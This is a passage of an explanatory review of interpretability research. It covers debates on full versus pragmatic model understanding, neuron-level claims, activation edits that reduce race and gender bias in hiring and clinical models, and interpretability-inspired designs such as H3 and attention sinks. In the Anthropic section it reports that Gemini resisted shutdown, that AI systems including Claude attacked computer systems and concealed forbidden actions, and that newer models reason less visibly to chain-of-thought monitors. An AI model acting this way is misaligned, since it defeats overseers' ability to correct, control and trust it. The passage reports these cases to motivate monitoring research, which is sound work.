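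The two results aren't directly comparable, because one group explained an existing model and the other built a model that would be easy to explain. Gao admits this, and says the technique can't scale to the most advanced models. He hopes it could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying this version would make GPT-2 easier to understand. He also thinks researchers could explain a small part of what an existing model does by linking it to a sparse one.

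A commenter on the essay argues that full human understanding is unattainable because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Gao might answer that people only need to be able to look up whatever a particular question requires. The commenter thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer, they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. A team that divides up the explanation faces the same difficulty, since somebody still has to rule out interactions between the parts.

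Gao could settle for explanations that are merely much more reliable than those of the pragmatic approach. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but is discouraged by components that compensate for one another or work against the model's final answer. The commenter also finds it unclear why anyone would still call a project with that goal "ambitious". Still, the commenter likes most of the research Gao describes and wants it to continue. The two disagree mainly about whether it makes sense to aim for something that may be impossible.

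### Curiosity and the choice of measure

In "In defense of curiosity", Bau argues that nobody can yet tell which techniques will matter. This supports open-ended research, but it doesn't imply that anyone will ever explain a whole model. A critic makes a similar argument in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and others reply that most progress comes from small, practical steps and that scientific curiosity helped create the dangers of AI.

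The DeepMind team's description of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic gives some support to research driven by curiosity. The group's steering work on Sonnet 4.5 began when they wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two exploring what the model's "assistant" character was before they found a direction in its activations that seemed to represent it. They asked practical questions only after that, such as whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for a final check but not for guiding the research.

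The DeepMind team also explores, but usually stops after about two weeks to look for a testable result. The team thinks Lindsey's group can be more relaxed because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to find. This may limit how far others can copy the group's success.

Yogesh has a more basic objection to using practical tasks as the measure. Interpretability research is expensive, and when reviewers compare it with cheaper black-box methods, only the projects that beat those methods survive, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Researchers could in principle score understanding and practical effect separately, but he thinks the practical score ends up outweighing the other, and that researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

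A researcher who cared only about AxBench's steering score would stop at prompting and learn nothing about the model's internals. But measures of understanding can mislead too. DeepMind's team spent months improving how accurately its sparse autoencoders reproduced the model's activations without finding out whether the features were useful. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by using their explanation to predict something surprising and then checking the prediction. Venhoff and Arcuschin did this, and it doesn't require choosing between Yogesh's two aims.

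### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic has also shifted towards present problems. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

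Lindsey's reasons differ from those of the DeepMind team, which was disappointed with the progress of ambitious research. He stresses that Anthropic needs interpretability more than before, partly because models' written reasoning may be revealing less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants to improve, test and deploy white-box monitors.

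The other reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has put considerable effort into these investigations. It still does basic science, but now studies how models reason and how training carries over to new situations at several levels, not only at the level of small components.

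Reading the chain of thought worked well when Gemini resisted being shut down, but it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. This complicates the advice to start with the simplest method. If later models do more of that reasoning without writing it down, white-box methods could become the best option even if they don't improve. A comparison made in 2025 may underrate white-box methods for those models, but it would be a mistake to assume they are better without repeating the comparison.

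### Cammarata's claim about neurons

Seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that full understanding might be much closer than people thought. His essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, challenges a belief he had helped to establish, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This idea, known as superposition, was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

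An article in the Hindustan Times (2026) describes one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as a random mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length, including some examples from language models. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation: a neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect related things as well. Another neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. This looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found more "pr" words.

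In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4% of them. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of weights.

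Many readers compare the 90% with a figure from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI and could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one concerns an older and much smaller model. Cammarata now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. A sample of that size should be accurate to within about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise from 1.7%.

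A change in standards might explain part of it. Cammarata now works with far better AI tools, but a neuron can also count as having one main job even if it has offshoots. The same neuron might fail a stricter test that required the explanation to predict all of its activity. It is also easier to find a common theme in examples one has already seen than to predict new ones. Researchers could check for this by writing an explanation from half of the examples and using it to predict the neuron's activity on the rest. This check is worth doing because the neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of text but lost it in another.

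Nanda's objection would apply even if all the explanations passed. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. This illustrates his earlier point that parts which each look harmless may combine into something unexpected.

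Researchers can also have a high chance of understanding each neuron but a low chance of understanding all the neurons in a computation. Suppose a computation involves 50 neurons and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they understand all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 97% per neuron, it is still only about 22%.

Cammarata would dispute the assumption of independence. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer helps to solve the ones that cross it, and thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out only the parts related to deception. If he is right, the chance of understanding the entire computation rises as researchers understand more of the network. But they would also have to understand how neurons interact, which a list of the neurons' main functions leaves out.

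One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while a post that Mowshowitz quotes says that interpretability researchers, Gao among them, found it merely "fine". Mowshowitz considers it important work that makes some tasks look easier, but doesn't think it shows that interpretability is nearly solved. His view seems right, because the results weaken the argument that neurons are too jumbled to study but don't address the argument that understanding the pieces may not reveal what the model will do.

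### What would decide between the aims

A fair contest would give auditors a model with a planted fault but no labelled examples of it, so that they couldn't train a probe to detect it. One group would have prompts, the chain of thought and basic steering, while a second would also have a map of the model's neurons or circuits. If the second group regularly found faults that the first missed, this would be good evidence that detailed understanding helps. The organisers would have to count the work and computing needed to make the map, since a simpler method might find just as much with the same resources.

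Gao's claim about future models needs a separate test, because an explanation could work very well for one model and be useless for the next. Researchers could fully explain a small model, write down what they expect to find in a larger or differently designed one, and then check. If the first explanation saved them most of the work on the second model, they would have a strong reason to keep pursuing full understanding. If they had to start again with each model, developers would probably do better to work on quick, targeted tools.

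The choice also depends on timing. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, a research programme that needs ten may finish too late. One of Gao's supporters thinks the ambitious work could still arrive in time if AI does much of the labour. That is possible, but AI would also speed up the search for simpler methods.

Even good answers to these questions wouldn't settle how much assurance developers should demand. A probe that catches half of attempts at misuse may be well worth having if it costs almost nothing to run. But neither such a probe nor a map that leaves 3% of the neurons unexplained can prove that a model has no hidden aim.

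## Does looking inside help find and remove bias?

Most researchers who edit a model's internals to reduce bias look for where the model represents race or gender, then remove or change that representation. Researchers can check whether an edit made the model's decisions fairer, for example by swapping the names on job applications.

### Removing a direction from the activations

To remove a concept such as race, researchers first find a direction v in the activations that encodes it. For example, they can subtract one group's average activation from the other's, as with the cooking probe, and scale the result to length 1. They then replace each activation x with

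x′ = x − (x · v)v

where x · v is the activation's score on that direction, calculated as for a probe.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (3, 1). The score of x on v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the researchers subtract 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from x. This leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero on v. They do the same to every other activation, so later layers can't use this direction to tell the groups apart.

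After researchers remove one direction that separates two groups, the model may still be able to use another. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for one group and (0, 0) for the other, but the researchers worked from unrepresentative examples and estimated the separating direction v as (1, 0). Removing v turns the averages into (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the second number still differs between the groups. With a better estimate, the averages would be equal and a simple probe would fail to tell the groups apart, but a more complicated calculation might still succeed. For example, if one group's activations lie at −3 and 3 along some other direction and the other group's lie at −1 and 1, both groups average zero, but their distances from zero differ.

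In 2016, researchers removed a gender direction from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words, and the usual measure of bias improved. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias was still there, although the usual measure no longer captured it. Words with similar gender associations were still close together, so a classifier could largely recover which words had been "male" and which "female".

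Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a gentler edit. Instead of setting the score to zero, they set it to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores:

x′ = x − (x · v − b)v

If the groups average 3 and 1 on v, then b is 2, and (3, 1) becomes (2.64, 0.52), which is much closer to the original. The smaller change matters because a score of zero may be far outside the range the network normally handles. In early trials, zeroing the directions left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

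### The hiring test

Karvonen and Marks asked models to decide whether an employer should interview each job candidate. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs about fairness.

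Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked, and they seemed to work in a simple version of the test. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the gaps grew in all four open models. The table shows the racial gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model chose Black candidates more often. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

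| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | With details, after the edit | MMLU before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% |

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of about 7–9 points in the same direction. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini and an older Claude model for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gaps were only 0–4 points. They grew to 5–8 points when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

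The models generally favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused these gaps, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted that language.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. When the prompt included Meta's details, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points with an instruction that stressed the legal consequences of discrimination and 15 with an instruction to check for hidden assumptions. The instructions didn't prevent bias, but they may have reduced it. Karvonen and Marks don't report results for this test without any instruction, so there is no baseline for comparison.

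All these findings came from black-box testing. The researchers noticed the problem because they made the prompts more realistic, which didn't require reading the models' activations. The models' written reasoning didn't help reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name "Tamika Williams", citing in part her 20 years of experience, and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", citing in part his mainly military background.

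### What the edit changed

The edit does depend on the models' internals. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using short invented scenarios from an earlier study rather than the résumés. They applied the midpoint edit to every token in every layer of the four open models. As the table shows, the average racial gap fell to less than one point in each model. The edit also worked with details from General Motors and a demand for top candidates, so it didn't depend on one company's description.

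Three of the models lost little general ability, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU. The researchers link this drop to Gemma-3's unusually large activation values and suggest that employers might have to choose a different model or refine the edit.

Averages over the four instructions make the edit look more precise than it was, and an employer would use only one instruction. After the edit, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 points with one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 points with another, and these gaps partly cancel out in the average. The paper's statement that bias was always below 2.5% refers to these averages. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. Some of that 5.4-point gap may be chance, since it is a difference of 12 interviews among 222 applications from each sex.

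The edit also changed how many people got interviews. Gemma-3 12B had chosen 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates, and afterwards it chose about 67% of both. The edit seems to have made the model more likely to choose candidates in general, because closing the gap alone wouldn't raise both rates above 59%. Karvonen and Marks, however, say such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias. Mistral had chosen 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates, and afterwards it chose about 33% of both, so it closed the gap by rejecting more Black candidates. Neither result shows that the edited model picks better candidates.

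### Locating gender and race in clinical models

Researchers can also change a model's activations to find where it represents someone's group. Vig and colleagues (2020) did this for gender in GPT-2. They took sentences about people in stereotyped jobs, such as nursing, and versions that stated the person's gender, and swapped individual activations between the two. This let them trace the model's choice of "he" or "she" to particular neurons and attention heads.

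Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied similar methods to medicine. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to invent patients with particular diseases. Of the patients it invented with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% in American studies. The researchers then took the activation at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and used it to replace the activation at the name of the disease, in one feed-forward block near the middle of the network. When they doubled its strength, every invented patient was a man, and the text remained fluent.

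The activation for "prostate" had the same effect, so the model apparently represents maleness in much the same way whether a text states or implies it. It also worked outside medicine, switching the model from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in stereotypically female jobs, such as "The nurse was fired because".

Race was harder to change. OLMo described 69% of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as Black, and 74% of those with hepatitis B as Asian. Replacing an activation in a single layer changed these proportions less than it had for gender. Replacing activations in several neighbouring layers at once worked better, but still only partly, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely than information about gender.

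Ahsan and colleagues then tested a prediction that might affect care. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, removed words that revealed gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. When they inserted a "female" activation, the model predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often than with a "male" one. With "Black" instead of "White", the difference was about 8 points, though it varied considerably with the wording of the question. The gap between men and women isn't proof of unfairness, because doctors do diagnose depression more often in women. But the researchers hadn't changed the symptoms described in the notes, so the model's predictions relied on an assumption about the group as well as the evidence about the individual.

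Writing the patient's gender or race in the prompt produced gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points in the same directions. The internal method therefore confirmed a bias that an ordinary test could find. It didn't reduce that bias, because it changed which group the model assigned a patient to rather than how much the group influenced the answer.

### A feature that linked race with crime

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or White. They used discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and two small Gemma-2 models. The most predictive feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to conditions that are more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

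A dictionary can therefore reveal stereotypes that nobody had thought to test for. Ahsan and Wallace found these associations by reading the passages that activated the feature. They first had to check the feature labels against medical text. One feature labelled as being about car repairs actually responded to replacement heart valves in hospital notes.

Ahsan and Wallace next strengthened the feature and asked the models whether each patient was likely to become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, while strengthening features for White patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. They conclude that making a patient "more Black" increases the predicted risk. But the feature also responds to violence and arrest, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. Even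 then, it would be worrying that the model represents being Black together with violence and arrest.

Removing the feature worked well in a simple task. When asked to invent patients who abused cocaine, the smaller model described 88% of them as Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

More realistic tasks gave nearly the opposite result. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real hospital notes or detailed cases, changed only the stated race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. This time they removed every race-related feature that they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This made no difference to the racial gap in three of five comparisons and narrowed it slightly in the other two. The largest gap was for fibroids (growths in the womb), where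 calling the patient Black rather than White multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.67 before the features were removed and about 1.58 after.

A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five comparisons and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical concepts when a model reasons about a real case. If so, removing more features might also remove information the model needs for a diagnosis.

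Ahsan and Wallace's result doesn't contradict the hiring study, because the two studies made different edits. Karvonen and Marks changed whole directions in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed a few dictionary features in one layer and saw no improvement when they tried five. The hiring task may also have been easier, since a résumé contains less information that is legitimately related to race than a medical record does.

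### Neurons that name a group

Hu, Li and Gao (*Tracing the Latent Threads*, 2026) looked for representations of race in individual neurons of three open models with seven or eight billion weights. They found that these were spread over many neurons, which responded to different aspects of race, such as group names, countries, languages and surnames. Some neurons linked to Native Americans were associated with words about colonisation, and some linked to Black people were associated with slavery or racial slurs.

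In one test, the models read a sentence from a clinical note that mentioned a patient's language or country and guessed the patient's race. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. When the researchers reversed the effect of neurons associated with the word "Asian" and reran the misclassified cases, Llama answered about 80% of them correctly. A similar edit corrected all 27 of Qwen2.5-7B's errors of this kind, but when the edit was four times as strong, Qwen failed to give a usable answer in 63% of these cases.

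These corrections are weaker evidence than they seem. The neurons were in the last four layers, close to the model's output, and the prompt offered only three options. Making the model less likely to output "Asian" would change many wrong answers to "White" even if the model still associated language with race in the same way. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses or treatment. They also found that the most active neurons weren't always the most influential, so a developer who selected neurons by activity alone could edit the wrong ones.

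### Side effects of steering

An edit aimed at one bias can also change another. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this with 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, all related to social bias or politics. Moderate steering did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but stronger steering sharply reduced its accuracy.

One feature responded to discussions of gender bias. Strengthening it across the moderate range raised the model's score for gender bias by 10%, so a developer who relied on the feature's label could have made the problem worse. It also raised the score for age bias by 13%, although the feature didn't particularly respond to text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion affected answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. Anthropic concludes that the texts that activate a feature aren't a reliable guide to what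 strengthening it will do.

Strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance", or one for neutrality, worked better. Either change tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the first did so without reducing accuracy. But in a small comparison on political questions, prompts controlled the model about as precisely as adjusting features did.

### Detection, explanation and repair

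Varied, realistic black-box tests have a stronger record of detecting bias than looking inside the model. Karvonen and Marks tried to predict from the internals which models would become biased. In models that later showed larger gaps, features related to race or gender seemed to influence the decision more, even in simple tests. But they had few models and many ways to analyse them, and they worried about picking out patterns that confirmed what they expected. When they tried to predict which instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

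Black-box methods are also improving. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to test which characteristics of an applicant change a model's decisions on jobs, loans and university places. The method corrects for the number of characteristics tested and excludes those that appear in the model's reasoning, leaving the biases that someone reading the reasoning would miss. A dictionary of features could suggest more characteristics to test, as it did with imprisonment and cocaine. An employer would have to repeat any such test for each new model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared pairs of otherwise identical résumés and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models and depended on the prompt. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the models employers use now.

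The case for internal methods is stronger when the goal is to explain bias. In another version of the hiring test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An output test can't easily show whether the models were reacting to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. But the researchers removed most of the gap with an edit based on race directions they had learned from quite different texts, which is fairly strong evidence that the models were inferring race. The explanation is incomplete because nobody traced how the inference changed the decision or why it favoured Black candidates.

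The evidence on removing bias is the most mixed. In the hiring study, an internal edit worked where four carefully written instructions failed. Ahsan and Wallace found the opposite on their realistic tasks, where an instruction worked and an edit failed. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models. It roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. Two 2025 papers report success with related methods. Cyberey, Ji and Evans, in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, reduced gender bias with a direction they found without labelled examples, and *Shifting Perspectives* used 300 examples to find a direction for each of eight kinds of bias.

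Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *FairSteer* that fine-tuning, another way to reduce bias, takes a lot of computation and can make a model forget other things it has learned. Those are reasons to look for alternatives, but they don't show that internal edits remove more bias. Hu and colleagues credit Karvonen and Marks with showing that internal edits improve fairness more robustly than fine-tuning, but Karvonen and Marks compared their edit only with prompts. In AxBench, fine-tuning was better at steering models than most internal methods, so it won't necessarily do worse at reducing bias.

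Karvonen and Marks left out much of a real hiring process, including detailed job descriptions, and covered only two racial groups and two genders. An employer with access to a model's weights could still try their edit, then repeat the paired tests with its own job advertisements and the exact instruction it plans to use. It should check each group's interview rate as well as the gap, since an edit can close the gap by rejecting more people. Employers that rent a commercial model usually can't edit its activations, so they would have to rely on better prompts, outside checks or the company that built it.

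## Has understanding models led to better ones?

Potts answers the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved models with a list of successes that he says he could make very long. Such a list proves little by itself, because researchers often find a change that works and explain it afterwards. To judge each entry fairly, we need to know whether the analysis came first, whether the designers used it, and whether trial and error would have found the same change anyway. Nobody can be certain about the last point, but if other people reached the same design without the analysis, that counts against it.

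The oldest example is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus showed which parts of a picture activated each feature of an image classifier. They saw that the first layer of the leading network missed medium-sized detail and that its filters moved across the picture in steps that were too large. Guided by this analysis, they shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and halved the step. The share of pictures whose correct label wasn't among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. But someone trying out filter sizes could have found the same improvement, and other designers soon moved to 3 × 3 filters by experiment.

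### How an induction head works

A language model that has read the name "Oskar Brandt" once will usually predict "Brandt" when it next reads "Oskar", even if the name never appeared in its training data. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic traced this ability to particular components of small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In general terms, the text contains A followed by B, and later A again, and the model predicts B. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

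1. At B, a head in an earlier layer looks one position back and adds a record of A to B's list of numbers. The list now contains the information that the previous token was A.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, looks for a position whose list contains that record. It finds B and copies information about B to the current position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

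The head finds B by comparing lists. From the current position it computes a query q, and from each position j that it can see it computes a key kⱼ. Multiplying the two number by number and adding the results gives a score sⱼ. The head then turns the scores into shares of its attention:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

where the sum runs over every position it can see. If B scores 8 and 99 other positions score 0, B gets 2,981 / (2,981 + 99), or about 97% of the attention.

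Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In small models without feed-forward blocks, disabling the heads removed much of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time during training. The researchers also changed the architecture so that each key included some of the previous key, which builds in the first step of an induction head. This change let one-layer models form induction heads, which they normally can't do. The researchers made it to test their explanation rather than to produce a better model, but the same idea was soon used in one.

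### From induction heads to H3 and Based

Attention is expensive on long texts, because each new token has to be compared with every earlier one. State-space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size. In the earlier designs, the model updated the summary at each token x by a rule like

stateₜ = D × stateₜ₋₁ + E × xₜ

with the same D and E for every token. The cost per token stays constant however long the text is. But these models were worse at language than transformers, and the rule suggests why. How strongly a token remains in the summary depends on how long ago it appeared, and nothing in the rule compares the current token with an earlier one.

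In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for what state-space models lacked by testing them on two artificial tasks that researchers had linked to in-context learning. In the induction task, a marker appears in a string of random tokens, and when it appears again the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. In the recall task, the model reads a list of pairs and then has to complete one of them. State-space models did badly on the first task and imperfectly on the second, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, that could do both.

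H3 carries the previous token's key forward by one position and multiplies it by the current token's content v. Leaving out the gradual fading of old entries, the summary S becomes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ₋₁vₜᵀ

where kvᵀ is the table of every number in k multiplied by every number in v. After the text A B C D A, the summary is

S = k_A v_Bᵀ + k_B v_Cᵀ + k_C v_Dᵀ + k_D v_Aᵀ

The layer then multiplies S by a query for the current token, A. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every term except the first is zero, and the result is v_B. The layer has done the induction head's calculation without searching the whole text. Carrying the key forward replaces the earlier head, as the mixed keys did in Olsson and colleagues' experiment.

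The table shows the results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text, so lower is better. Guessing would score 5% on the induction task and 25% on the recall task.

| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated state spaces (earlier state-space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
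| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. With two ordinary attention layers added, it scored 19.6 and beat the transformer. But gated state spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, and their inventors had already tried mixing in attention. So a developer who kept a little attention could have got nearly the same result without knowing about induction heads.

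The summary also has a limited capacity. Keys of 64 numbers allow at most 64 directions at right angles, so in a longer list the pairs start to interfere with each other. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this kind of failure matters in real text by comparing attention with designs related to H3. It found that 82% of the difference in perplexity came from recalling something mentioned earlier. On such recall, an attention model with 70 million weights did better than a model of the other type with 1.4 billion. In 2024 many of the same researchers built Based, which combines a fixed-size summary of distant text with exact attention to a short stretch of recent text. They reported that it matched Mamba, a leading state-space model, in perplexity and beat it by about 6 percentage points on tasks that need a lot of recall.

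Mamba's link to circuits research is less direct. Gu and Dao (2023) made the update rule depend on the current token, so that the model can keep information selectively. They built on H3's layout and used the induction task as one of two artificial tests. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the model solved the task on sequences of more than a million. But their main motivation was a broader idea about selecting information, which they might well have reached without the research on circuits.

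H3's designers say they used earlier work on circuits, but it's less clear that they needed it. Researchers had been testing networks on recall since at least 2014, long before anyone described an induction head, and both of H3's diagnostic tasks are black-box tests. *Zoology* also found its 82% by sorting models' predictions, not by reading activations. The work on circuits mainly gave researchers a reason to think that recall, out of the many abilities they might have tested, was worth designing a layer around.

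### Attention sinks

In many language models, attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of the text, even when it is a meaningless marker or a line break. Such a token is called an attention sink. Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to make chatbots run indefinitely (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A model stores keys and contents for all the text it has read, so memory runs out in a long conversation. When they tried to save memory by keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens as Llama-2-13B read a long book, perplexity rose to 5,158, which means the model was producing nonsense.

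The formula for attention explains the collapse. The shares always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful to it. During training, heads learn to put the unwanted attention on a token whose content has little effect on the output. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. Suppose this token, the sink, scores 10 and 1,000 other tokens score 0. The sink gets 22,026 / 23,026, or about 96% of the attention. If the software deletes the sink, the other tokens split all the attention, and each gets about 23 times as much as before.

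Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, and perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it made little difference which ones. The method worked on texts of up to four million tokens and ran as much as 22 times faster than recomputing the recent text for every new token. The model still can't use text that has been dropped.

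This is a good case for interpretability. The researchers first saw the fault in the model's behaviour, then looked at attention patterns, worked out what the first token was for, and based the remedy on that. "Keep the first few tokens" is simple enough that someone might have found it by chance, but the one close rival, *LM-Infinite*, which appeared a month earlier, also came out of an analysis of attention.

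### Gated attention

Designers can give attention heads a direct way to do nothing. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2023) studied why a few activations become so large that models are hard to store in low-precision numbers. It traced many of these activations to heads that were learning to leave their input unchanged. One of its solutions was a gate that multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. When the gate is near zero, the head can leave its input unchanged without extreme attention scores.

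Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested gates at much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They compared about 30 variants, in models with up to 15 billion weights and training runs of up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The best placed the gate right after the attention calculation:

output = σ(Wx) × (attention output)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. In one comparison, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 and the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, rose by about two points. Training was more stable. The average share of attention going to the first token dropped from 46.7% to 4.8%, and models coped better when the researchers extended the length of text they could read, gaining more than 10 points on a long-text test. Alibaba's Qwen team, which ran the study, used the gate in later models.

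These gains are useful, but it is hard to assign credit for them. Qiu and colleagues found the best position for the gate by trying many, and gates had been common in neural networks for decades. They attribute the improvement to the gate's added non-linearity and its ability to switch outputs off, and report the disappearance of sinks as a further result. So the study of sinks explains part of why this gate works, but the researchers chose it by trial and error. Bondarenko and colleagues, by contrast, added a gate because of what they had seen inside the model.

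OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a closer link to the earlier research. Each head has a learned number b in its attention formula:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sᵢ))

The shares can now add up to less than 1, so the head need not attend to anything. OpenAI's documentation compares this to attention sinks and to an earlier proposal by the programmer Evan Miller. Miller had reached much the same formula by thinking about the mathematics of attention and the problem of unusually large activations.

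### Registers, positions and fine-tuning

Something similar happens in image models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found unusually large activations at patches of plain background. Probes showed that these activations held little information about the patch itself but a lot about the whole image, so the model seemed to be using those patches to store and process global information. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose made the unusual activations disappear. One method of locating objects with the model's activations improved from 35% to 55%, while ordinary classification barely changed. The analysis clearly came before the improvement, and it would have been odd to try blank tokens without it.

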